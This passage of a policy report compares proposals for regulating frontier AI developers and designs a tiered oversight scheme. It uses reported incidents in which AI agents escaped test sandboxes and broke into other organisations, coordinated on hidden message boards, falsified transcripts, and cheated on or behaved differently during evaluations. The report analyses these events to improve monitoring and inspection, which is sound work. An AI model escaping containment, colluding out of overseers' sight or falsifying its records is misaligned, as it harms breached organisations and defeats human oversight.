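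For example, if a criminal used a certified developer's model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital couldn't sue the developer. But victims could still sue if a model escaped from the developer's own testing and defrauded them. The protection also wouldn't apply to a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it wouldn't change consumer protection or civil rights law.

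Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. Nobody can sue a phone company because a fraudster used its lines, and Ball thinks no company could afford to pay for every misuse of something as general as intelligence. He also expects lawsuits to produce poor safety standards, because judges and juries without expertise would set them case by case. A single bad ruling could set American developers back by months in their competition with China.

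He adds that lawsuits are wasteful. Only about half the money that courts award in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal scheme that compensates people for vaccine injuries. But that scheme pays the people who were injured, whereas under Ball's plan the hospital could sue only whoever had misused the model, and a criminal is often hard to find and rarely able to pay.

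Developers with Ball's certificate would be inspected more than those without one, because only certified developers would have a yearly audit. In return, they would get relief from the penalty for causing harm. Fear of losing the certificate would then replace fear of that penalty as a reason to be careful.

An invented example shows how likely the loss of a certificate must be to replace the threat of damages. Suppose that a developer with good safeguards has a 3 percent chance each year of owing $1 billion for misuse of its models, and that weak safeguards would raise the chance to 5 percent. Without a certificate, good safeguards save the developer an average of $20 million a year. With a certificate that protects it from these damages, they save it nothing. If losing the certificate would leave it unprotected for two years, that would cost it about $60 million on average, even after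 it restored good safeguards. To be as careful as before, the developer would have to face at least a one in three chance each year of losing the certificate if its safeguards were weak. Yearly audits might achieve that, but only if auditors usually notice weak safeguards and usually act on them.

A private body could revoke the certificate of a developer that broke its standards. The commission could also revoke the body's own licence for negligence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection. Ball intends this to stop developers from all choosing the most lenient body. But the penalty may be too drastic to use, given that OSHA's regional offices hesitated over far smaller decisions. If three leading developers shared a certifier, revoking its licence would remove protection from all three, including any that had done nothing wrong.

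Ball also suggests milder versions. The full protection could apply only to incidents that cause less than $500 million of property damage, or a certificate could create only a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which victims could try to disprove. Either change would preserve more of the developer's incentive to prevent harm, though Ball expects some developers would not join if the protection were too weak.

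A 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given developers certified by a private body legal protection against injury claims. Under ARI's plan, no examination result would protect a developer from liability.

### Rating the audit instead of the developer

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. The levels measure how confident outsiders can be in an audit, so a developer could receive a high-level audit and still get very poor results.

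At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. Level 1 matches the best current practice. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and look at risks across the whole company. At level 4, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not feasible yet. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2, in the near term, for the companies closest to the state of the art. The most capable companies would therefore get the most demanding audits, even if they had good records.

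The rewards would come mainly from buyers and insurers. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when buying AI systems and to require their frontier AI suppliers to insure against AI risks. A company with good audits might then win more contracts or pay lower premiums. Unlike VPP's exemption, these rewards don't make problems harder to detect. Brundage and colleagues also want legal protection for good-faith AI auditors and safety researchers, without leaving a gap in liability.

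A good audit result might not last long, because each finding would list its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one stopped being true. If a developer changed a model's safeguards a week after an audit, the finding about those safeguards could expire that week. A VPP site, by contrast, can change a great deal between evaluations and keep its Star status.

Such a rule works only if someone notices the change. The paper therefore proposes occasional deep reviews of slow-changing matters such as safety culture, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. It also proposes a body that would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

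Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and could gain from a larger market for audits. This is a reason to want the overseer to be independent of those organisations, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

### Private verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would choose its own IVO from those the government had licensed. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safety framework, management and safeguards reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or a model escaping control, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. A very useful model could therefore pass with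 more risk than a less useful one, so a pass wouldn't show which of two developers was safer.

The bill comes closest to earned relief in the timing of the IVO's reports. The IVO would have to report at least every six months, but would otherwise decide how often to report based on how severe the risks were and how they were changing. It could report monthly on a developer with weak safeguards and twice a year on one with strong ones. This would resemble the NRC's combination of baseline and supplemental inspection, though the NRC follows fixed rules and the IVO would use its own judgement. Because the timing would depend on risk and not on past conduct, the IVO might still report more often on a careful developer with a very powerful model than on a careless one with a weaker model.

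The only other benefit of a good report would be a better reputation. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, making it hard for the developer to suppress a bad one. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether the fixes were adequate.

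A good assessment could also lapse quickly. If the IVO learned that its earlier finding no longer held, it would have to report this within seven days. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill would create, could demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident. If the IVO decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) gives a limit of 45 days for a provisional suspension order and 90 days for a final one, which the Secretary could renew only after a new finding.

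The NRC's Action Matrix has several steps between a good rating and a shutdown, more than the FRONTIER Act has. A developer that denied its IVO access or failed to answer a report could be fined up to $1 million a day, but the bill sets no fine for a bad assessment in itself. It lets the Under Secretary write rules on when a developer must take corrective action. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has championed the IVO model, welcomed the bill but asked for more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his proposal.

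Daniel King expects competition to improve the IVOs, because developers will avoid any that are slow or incompetent. But developers would have a similar reason to avoid a strict one. The main counterweight is that the government must revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO has verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This is a serious penalty, but the exception may encourage IVOs to recommend every fix they can think of.

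The bill protects IVOs from lawsuits but offers developers no similar protection. After a catastrophe, victims could sue an IVO only if its willful misconduct had caused death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. ARI accepts some such protection while the government examines the same risks itself, but it wants IVOs to be liable for negligence once public safety depends mainly on their work. This seems right, because an IVO that developers choose and victims can't sue has little to fear except the authority that licenses it.

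### Permission to release a model

Mike Sexton of Third Way, a centrist think tank, proposes in *Check Before Launch* (2026) that the government require a review before any frontier model reaches the public. Either IVOs or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, would review the model. A model that failed couldn't go on sale.

Sexton's main example is the government's treatment of Anthropic's model Fable 5. On 12 June 2026 the government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to the model worldwide. It acted after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who hadn't taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. Sexton points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable, was treated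 very differently. He worries that a developer's relationship with the White House now matters as much as the evidence.

If Sexton is right, developers could gain a lot from a formal review, since a pass would make release more predictable even if the review took time. But a good record wouldn't earn a developer a faster review. Sexton calls for "tiered" release, but the tiers apply to users, with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure getting a new model before everyone else.

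Sexton wants evaluations to continue after release, and he wants decisions to block or release a model to be temporary and reversible where possible. He admits that a government agency might take years to review a product that developers update every few months, and that a future president could misuse the agency's powers. He also admits that IVOs could become rubber stamps because they depend on the developers that pay them.

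CAISI couldn't do this work on its current budget of $15 million a year, and Sexton wants at least $100 million. He criticizes the FRONTIER Act for not requiring anyone, in the government or at an IVO, to decide before a model's release whether to block it.

### Government examination of every developer

ARI's plan is the closest to the NRC's approach. The government would examine every developer that had used at least 10²⁶ operations to train a model and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. One team would test the models, and another would continuously supervise the developer's safety practices, as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. The examinations would cover five areas: weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, and loss of control.

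Examiners would check whether a developer followed its safety framework and whether the framework met federal standards. Private verifiers could eventually help check whether developers follow their frameworks, but ARI would always leave judging the frameworks themselves to the government.

At first, the government would conduct every examination. Once an area had enough accredited verifiers, the government and a verifier chosen by the developer would each examine the developer in that area. Later, a verifier assigned by the government could take over the government's examination, though the government would still conduct a share of the examinations in every area. These changes would depend on the supply of verifiers, so a developer couldn't earn them by performing well.

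Under ARI, a developer with perfect results would still be subject to examination and would get no legal presumption in its favour. However, a developer that corrected mistakes in its own filings in good faith would avoid a penalty, and nobody would be penalised merely for a truthful disclosure. These protections give developers a reason to tell the regulator more, which an exemption would not.

ARI argues that the government has to do the examinations because no healthy market for private verification exists and one may never develop. The weak point is capacity, since two examinations in each of the five areas would come to 50 per cycle for just five developers. ARI concedes that the government probably can't keep examining every developer continuously as their number grows. Ball objects more broadly to a single government regulator and prefers several private bodies that can try different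 methods.

ARI would also forbid the government from lowering safety margins when it updates its standards. That rule covers only what developers must achieve, so the government could still cut examinations after some years with few problems, as the NRC did in 2026, as long as it kept conducting some share of them. The system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

### Comparing the five proposals

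These proposals rely on assessments of current safeguards, a particular model or the quality of an audit. None of them uses a developer's results over several years, the way OSHA uses a worksite's injury rate.

| Proposal | Who judges | What a good result brings | What remains | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private certification | Licensed private bodies | Protection from tort claims over other people's misuse | Yearly audit; liability for the developer's own conduct | The body revokes the certificate, or the government revokes the body's licence |
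| Assurance levels | Private auditors | Trust, and possibly contracts and cheaper insurance | Monitoring and further audits | Findings lapse when their assumptions fail |
| FRONTIER Act | An IVO that the developer chooses | Reputation, and perhaps less frequent reports | IVO report at least every six months; yearly compliance audit | The IVO reports that its finding no longer holds |
| Review before release | CAISI or IVOs | Permission to release the model | Evaluation after release | The government blocks or restricts the model |
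| Government examination | The government, later with private verifiers | No relief | Examination in every area of risk | There is no special status to lose |

Private certification is the only one of these proposals that removes a major legal threat to developers. It also depends most on the certifier being right, because a wrongly certified developer would keep its protection until someone noticed the mistake. Under the other proposals, victims can still sue the developer if an auditor or IVO is wrong, so at least one outside check remains.

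### The FRONTIER Act in Congress

The FRONTIER Act is the only bill among the five, and it isn't law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September 2026.

The bill grew out of a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release in June, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing its limits on state AI laws, Daniel King reports. The sponsors then narrowed those limits and cut most of the unrelated material. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had called the draft "net-negative as written", described the new version as by far the best AI safety bill anyone had introduced.

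The bill's remaining limits on states still matter to developers, because they would stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what this clause targets. If the clause displaced Illinois's audits, developers would mainly answer to one set of federal rules on these subjects. That would reduce their compliance work, but it would do so regardless of how careful they are.

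ARI's proposal would override less state law. A developer could satisfy a state rule by complying with a federal one only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well. States could still set stricter rules.

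## Designing tiered oversight for frontier AI developers

None of the American proposals adjusts oversight to a developer's record over several years, so a regulator that wanted to offer earned relief for AI would have to design it. Writers on AI policy have tended to borrow from other industries to argue for more scrutiny. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) cites aviation, healthcare and finance as models for reporting safety problems, and ARI takes its idea of continuous supervision from banking. The tiers, grades and thresholds below are this report's own, and illustrate how lessons from the VPP and the NRC could apply to AI.

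Two disclosures from July 2026 provide a hard test for tiered oversight. While OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks), the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had broken into three other organisations.

### Rating the company, including its internal work

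A regulator could rate a company, a single model, or a company's internal use of a model. Rating each released model would have missed the July breach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to a research model kept for internal use. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. A good result for the public product is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in the laboratory.

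The NRC rates a whole plant but judges it in separate cornerstones. For AI, the regulator could rate the company in four areas: released models; internal training, testing and use; protection of the model files against theft; and how well the company finds and reports its own problems. The worst area would set the tier, so a strong record on released models couldn't offset weak containment. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to look at the whole organisation, partly because a model can do harm without being released.

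The rating should also cover contractors. Irregular, an outside firm, supplied the test environments involved in Anthropic's breaches. A gap like the one in OSHA's rules on contractors' deaths could have kept these breaches out of Anthropic's rating.

### The minimum that no rating removes

OSHA can't afford permanent inspectors at the worksites it oversees, but an AI regulator probably could. Placing five resident inspectors at each of six developers would cost $12 million a year, assuming a full annual cost of $400,000 per inspector. That is less than CAISI's current budget. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes a similar idea in California, where an executive order of September 2026 contemplates placing private verifiers on site at frontier AI companies.

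Whatever its rating, every developer would have to accept:

- resident inspectors with a legal right to read records and question staff
- automated monitoring of every training run and test in which a model can use tools
- a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents and near misses, including those during testing
- an assessment of each major new model, beginning while it is still in training

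The summer's events support the second and third of these duties. OpenAI had systems that monitored its models' written reasoning, but it didn't run them on the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. California's law requires developers to report some critical incidents but excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A state official told a hearing in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, Mission Local reported.

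On-site inspectors won't be enough by themselves. Those at Davis-Besse saw most of the evidence without realising what it meant. At OpenAI, an internal team noticed some of the agents' behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July didn't know how significant it was. The regulator should therefore list events that must be reported directly to its own staff, whether or not anyone at the company thinks they matter.

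### Choosing inputs without an industry average

VPP compares a site's injuries with its industry's average. With six developers, an average would be nearly useless. If one developer had 12 incidents in a year and the others had one each, the average would be 2.8, and the other five would pass even if one of their incidents had been a disaster.

Counting incidents also rewards developers that don't look for them. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). A developer that hadn't reviewed its runs would have had nothing to report, so the lack of reports from other developers is not evidence that their models have stayed contained.

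The NRC's fixed thresholds are a better model, provided that they apply to measures a developer can't improve by looking less hard for problems. Two such measures are the share of tool-using runs that the developer's monitors cover and the time its staff take to respond to a severe alert. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The regulator could also plant harmless faults, such as an unauthorised network connection, and measure how long the developer takes to find them.

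Some warning signs stand out only against a developer's own past, just as the leakage at Davis-Besse stood out against the plant's own record. When OpenAI looked back at a training run that contributed to the research model, it found that the model had increasingly probed hidden files, system settings and the limits of its tools. The test itself was another warning sign, because no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those tasks made up 93 percent of the ones the agents discussed while working together. A regulator could track both cheaply.

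Inspectors who read only a sample of records would catch few incidents. Anthropic's three incidents involved only six of the 141,006 runs, so an inspector who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing any of the six. Inspectors would need software that searches every record.

The records themselves may be wrong. Two researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts evaluated, though only on a small scale. The regulator should therefore compare transcripts with network logs that the models can't reach.

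Test results have a related problem, because models may behave differently when tested. An earlier METR report, quoted by the Institute for Law and AI, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". A model that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests, much as a worksite can tidy up before an announced VPP visit. Models can also behave worse when they think they are being tested. Anthropic's models had been told they were in a simulation, and they attacked real systems partly because they thought those systems were part of the exercise. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence than a good record in ordinary use, though a bad result still deserves a response.

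### Grading findings without a risk model

The NRC grades many of its findings by how much they raise the chance of damage to a reactor core. There is no accepted way to do this for AI. Suppose a developer has three serious containment failures a year. The yearly risk of catastrophe would be about 27 percent if one in ten such failures led to one, and about 0.03 percent if one in 10,000 did. Nobody yet has the data to tell which figure is closer.

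For security and emergency planning, though, the NRC mostly uses set criteria. An AI regulator could do the same by counting how many safeguards failed. The table gives possible criteria for models that escape their limits. Misuse by customers and theft of a model would need separate criteria.

| Grade | What happened |
|---|---|
| Green | A model broke a rule, but the next safeguard stopped it |
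| White | A model got past a safeguard, for example by reaching the internet from a sealed test, but didn't enter anyone else's systems |
| Yellow | A model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems or took control of important systems at the developer |
| Red | A model caused deaths, serious injuries or severe damage, or the developer couldn't stop it |

A white finding would become yellow if the developer left it unresolved for 30 days, since the NRC also considers how long a fault lasts. Several incidents with the same underlying cause would count as one finding.

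These criteria grade failures of control without accounting for how likely each failure is to cause a catastrophe. A weak model that reaches the internet gets the same grade as a very capable one that does, although the more capable model is probably much more dangerous. The regulator could raise the grade for more capable models, but it would have to guess by how much.

### What a clean record can prove

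A regulator can't use a count of catastrophes in place of the missing risk model. Suppose five developers operate for three years without a catastrophe, for a total of 15 developer-years. If each has the same chance *p* of a catastrophe in any year, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)<sup>15</sup>, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.18. At 95 percent confidence, the clean record therefore rules out only a yearly chance above about 18 percent per developer.

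Three years without an incident at a single developer would rule out only a yearly chance of an incident above 63 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 incident-free developer-years, or 60 years for five developers. These figures hold only if the risk stays constant, and it won't if models keep becoming more capable.

Smaller failures are more common, so they provide evidence much faster. If a careless developer averages three yellow events a year and a careful one averages one every two years, the careless developer has a 5 percent chance of a year with none, and the careful one has a 61 percent chance. A clean year is then about 12 times as likely for the careful developer. If both fail to detect half of their yellow events, the ratio falls to about 3.5. Graded precursors are the best reply to the statistical objection, but they depend heavily on good monitoring.

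### What each tier adds or lifts

A developer can replace its main model several times in a year, whereas a reactor in steady operation keeps mostly the same equipment from one quarter to the next. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and be hard to detect. A developer's good record with one model may therefore not apply to the next.

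The regulator would therefore have to reassess a developer with each major model, which leaves little time for lighter inspection. Suppose a developer starts using a new model every four months. If inspectors need six weeks to assess it and then require eight weeks of trouble-free use, the developer would get only about three weeks of relief before the next model.

Relief from paperwork avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the current model being safe. New York, for example, will require large developers to send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Current guidance sets quarterly deadlines, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A developer with a good record could file twice a year instead. Reports of incidents and near misses would still be due within 72 hours.

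| Tier | What puts a developer there | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reduced paperwork | Twelve months with nothing worse than green, full monitoring and no overdue repairs | Two routine reports a year instead of four, and no need to resubmit unchanged material |
| 2. Standard | Every developer at the start, and later any that doesn't qualify for another tier | The minimum, plus a check on the cause and repair of any white finding |
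| 3. Added inspection | One open yellow finding, or three white | A specialist team looks for causes across the company, and the affected kind of work restarts only when the regulator agrees |
| 4. Restricted | One red finding, two yellow, or deliberate concealment | The regulator decides which training, testing and internal use can continue |

Developers start in Tier 2 because a top rating should require evidence. If nearly all of them were in Tier 1, as nearly all reactors are in the NRC's top column, the rating would do little to identify the best ones. The table also lets white findings add up, which the NRC's rules no longer do.

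Paperwork relief is a small reward. A developer might value its public rating more, and would probably care most about avoiding a halt to its work under Tier 3 or 4. Kolt and colleagues suggest a further benefit, which wouldn't reduce scrutiny. Under their plan, only developers that share information about risks and safeguards would receive it from the others.

### Suspending status and choosing who decides

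OSHA has up to 30 days to make a VPP site inactive after a death. That is too slow for AI agents, which took about two days to get from stolen passwords to deep access at Hugging Face. A developer should lose Tier 1 on the day the regulator learns of a possible yellow or red event, before anyone decides who was at fault. A mistaken demotion would do little harm, since the developer would only have to file a few more reports.

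Blocking an inspector, missing a reporting deadline or retaliating against a whistleblower should have the same effect. OSHA already removes VPP sites automatically for retaliation.

Severe consequences give developers a reason to hide incidents. Suppose that a developer that reports a yellow event spends six months in Tier 3, and one that hides it spends 24 months in Tier 4 if the regulator finds out. If a month in Tier 4 were no worse than a month in Tier 3, hiding the event would be in the developer's interest unless the chance of discovery were above 25 percent. Victims can't be relied on to report incidents. When Anthropic contacted the organisations its models had breached, it could at first reach only two of them, and neither had noticed the breach. Inspectors would need their own access to logs to make discovery likely enough to deter concealment.

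Government officials should decide the grades, using published criteria. Kolt and colleagues argue that any agency receiving safety reports needs secure systems, technical skill, legal authority and independence. The official who decides the grades shouldn't also be responsible for promoting the scheme, as OSHA's regional administrators are, or the AI industry.

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows the limits of inspection by invitation. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose which dates they could examine, excluded its own investigation and planned repairs from their review, and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. To their credit, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions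 about the report's wording, though they stand by their findings. An inspector with a legal right of entry wouldn't have that worry.

According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a thorough investigation requires investigators to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. The regulator could hire private verifiers for some of this work. ARI would have developers pay into a fund run by the regulator, so that verifiers don't depend directly on the companies they examine. It would also rotate the verifiers.

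### An invented developer

The table follows an invented developer, Larkfield, through the scheme.

| Month | What happens | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The scheme begins | 2 |
| 13 | Larkfield completes a year with nothing worse than green | 1 |
| 15 | It starts to train a major new model, which inspectors begin to assess | 1 |
| 17 | An agent in a sealed test reaches the internet. Larkfield reports this the next day, and the regulator grades it white | 2 |
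| 18 | Before Larkfield finishes the repair, another agent uses a different route to enter a supplier's server. The regulator grades this yellow and stops similar tests | 3 |
| 22 | Inspectors are satisfied with the repairs and close both findings | 2 |
| 34 | Larkfield completes another clean year | 1 |

Larkfield lost its top rating for 17 months even though it reported both events itself. The penalty was milder than its length suggests, because for most of that time it only meant extra paperwork. The four months without similar tests would have been a much greater burden, but Larkfield could have shortened them by finding the cause sooner. A reactor can return to the NRC's top column as soon as it closes its findings, while Larkfield has to wait another year. This is because a repair removes only one fault, and a top rating should mean that a developer rarely has such faults.

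### The breach of Hugging Face

If the scheme had been running since the start of 2025, OpenAI might well have been in Tier 1 in early May 2026, because the regulator might not have known of anything against it. The table applies the illustrative rules to what OpenAI says happened next. Wijk and colleagues did not check OpenAI's full account.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the rules would have done |
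|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a message for other agents, although they were meant to be isolated | Nothing, unless monitors caught it |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet, and an internal team saw signs of this | White finding, Tier 2, report due by early June |
| 26 June | Agents gained administrator control of an internal software service | Yellow finding, Tier 3 |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after the service failed | Report due by 8 July, and no further tests without the regulator's agreement |
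| 8 July | OpenAI finished rebuilding the service, and agents in the resumed tests set up a new message board | The tests would not have resumed |
| 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Second yellow finding, Tier 4 |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity and connected it to the breach | – |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its involvement | – |

If the team that saw the signs in May had recognised that it had to report them, the regulator could have heard in early June, more than five weeks before the breach. Otherwise, the security incident of 5 July would still have triggered a report at least three days before the breach and delayed the tests. In fact, outsiders learned of OpenAI's role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

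Inspectors might still have agreed too early to let the tests resume. OpenAI's security staff had closed the route they knew about and rebuilt the service, and an inspector who had never heard of the message board could easily have accepted that the problem was fixed. The May report would mainly have helped by allowing one person to connect the two events. About 1,200 agents eventually used the new board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

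The second yellow finding is also debatable. The stronger view is that restarting the tests without understanding the first event was a separate failure, but OpenAI could argue that both events had the same cause and should count once, which would leave it in Tier 3.

Mission Local cites a Reuters report that linked OpenAI to another incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. If that is right, OpenAI should have been in Tier 3 that month, and a regulator relying on voluntary disclosure wouldn't have known until September.

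### Anthropic's three breaches

Anthropic would probably have lost Tier 1 in April, before anyone knew about its breaches. KQED reports that a researcher asked an early version of its Mythos model to break out of an isolated system, and that the model went further than asked and found a way to the wider internet. The researcher had asked for the breakout, but the extra step fits the white grade.

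The first of the three breaches also happened in April, but Anthropic found it only in late July. It began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. The cause was a misunderstanding with Irregular that left supposedly sealed environments connected to the internet.

A 72-hour deadline would have made almost no difference here, because it starts when the developer discovers an incident. The regulator would have heard by 27 July, three days before Anthropic told the public and about three months after the first breach. An inspector who followed up the white finding in April might have caught the problem earlier by checking whether other test environments, including those from suppliers, were sealed. Anthropic says that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the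 problem sooner.

All three breaches had the same underlying cause, so they would count as one yellow finding and put Anthropic in Tier 3. Anthropic argues that they were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well its models' behaviour fits what people intend. It points out that its newest model stopped once it recognised that its target was real. That is only partly reassuring, since an older model recognised the same thing and carried on. Whether the failure was one of operations or alignment should affect the repair more than the grade, because the organisations' systems were just as exposed either way.

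Anthropic deserves some reward for reviewing the incidents promptly. A quicker route out of Tier 3 would be a better reward than extending the NRC's exception for self-identified white findings to yellow ones, because a developer that has already found the cause and told the victims has done some of the inspectors' work. Extending the exception would go too far, because it would have left Anthropic's tier unchanged after its models had entered three organisations' systems.

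### The arguments for and against tiers

The best argument for tiers is that very few people can do this kind of inspection. Three researchers who examined one breach had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. If several developers had trouble at once, regulators following fixed rules would send the available specialists to the worst cases. They would also have to treat developers alike, regardless of their relations with the government in power.

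Tiers could also reward disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts that the law didn't require, and both received heavy criticism, while developers that said nothing received less. A scheme that punished concealment more than honest reporting would partly correct this imbalance. After OpenAI agents got into a government health website, an Australian review recommended considering deadlines for reporting such events and exploring protection for those who report near misses, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

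The main argument against tiers is that no developer yet has a record that justifies less scrutiny. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed that their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) predicts that such incidents will become more frequent and more serious as models improve. Under the illustrative rules, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could return to Tier 1 before the second half of 2027. Developers that have disclosed no such incidents are the most likely to reach it sooner, but they may also be the ones that have done the least to look for them.

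Tiers could also discourage useful tests. Both companies' incidents came from tests of hacking ability, which developers run to find out how dangerous a model is before releasing it. A developer that ran fewer of these tests would have fewer escapes and a better rating, but would know less about its models. The regulator would have to require a minimum amount of testing and have enough expertise to tell whether a developer had made its tests too easy.

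A top rating might also mislead customers and officials. Tier 1 would mean only that a developer had gone a year without a known failure of a certain kind, but the developer would probably market it as proof of safety. VPP has had this problem for decades with much simpler hazards.

The arguments for tiers mostly support adding inspection when a developer performs badly, while the arguments against them mostly concern easing it when a developer performs well. A regulator could therefore start with Tiers 2 to 4 and keep Tier 1 closed until it had tested the monitoring at every developer. Careful developers would lose little in the meantime, since Tier 1 would only spare them two routine reports a year.
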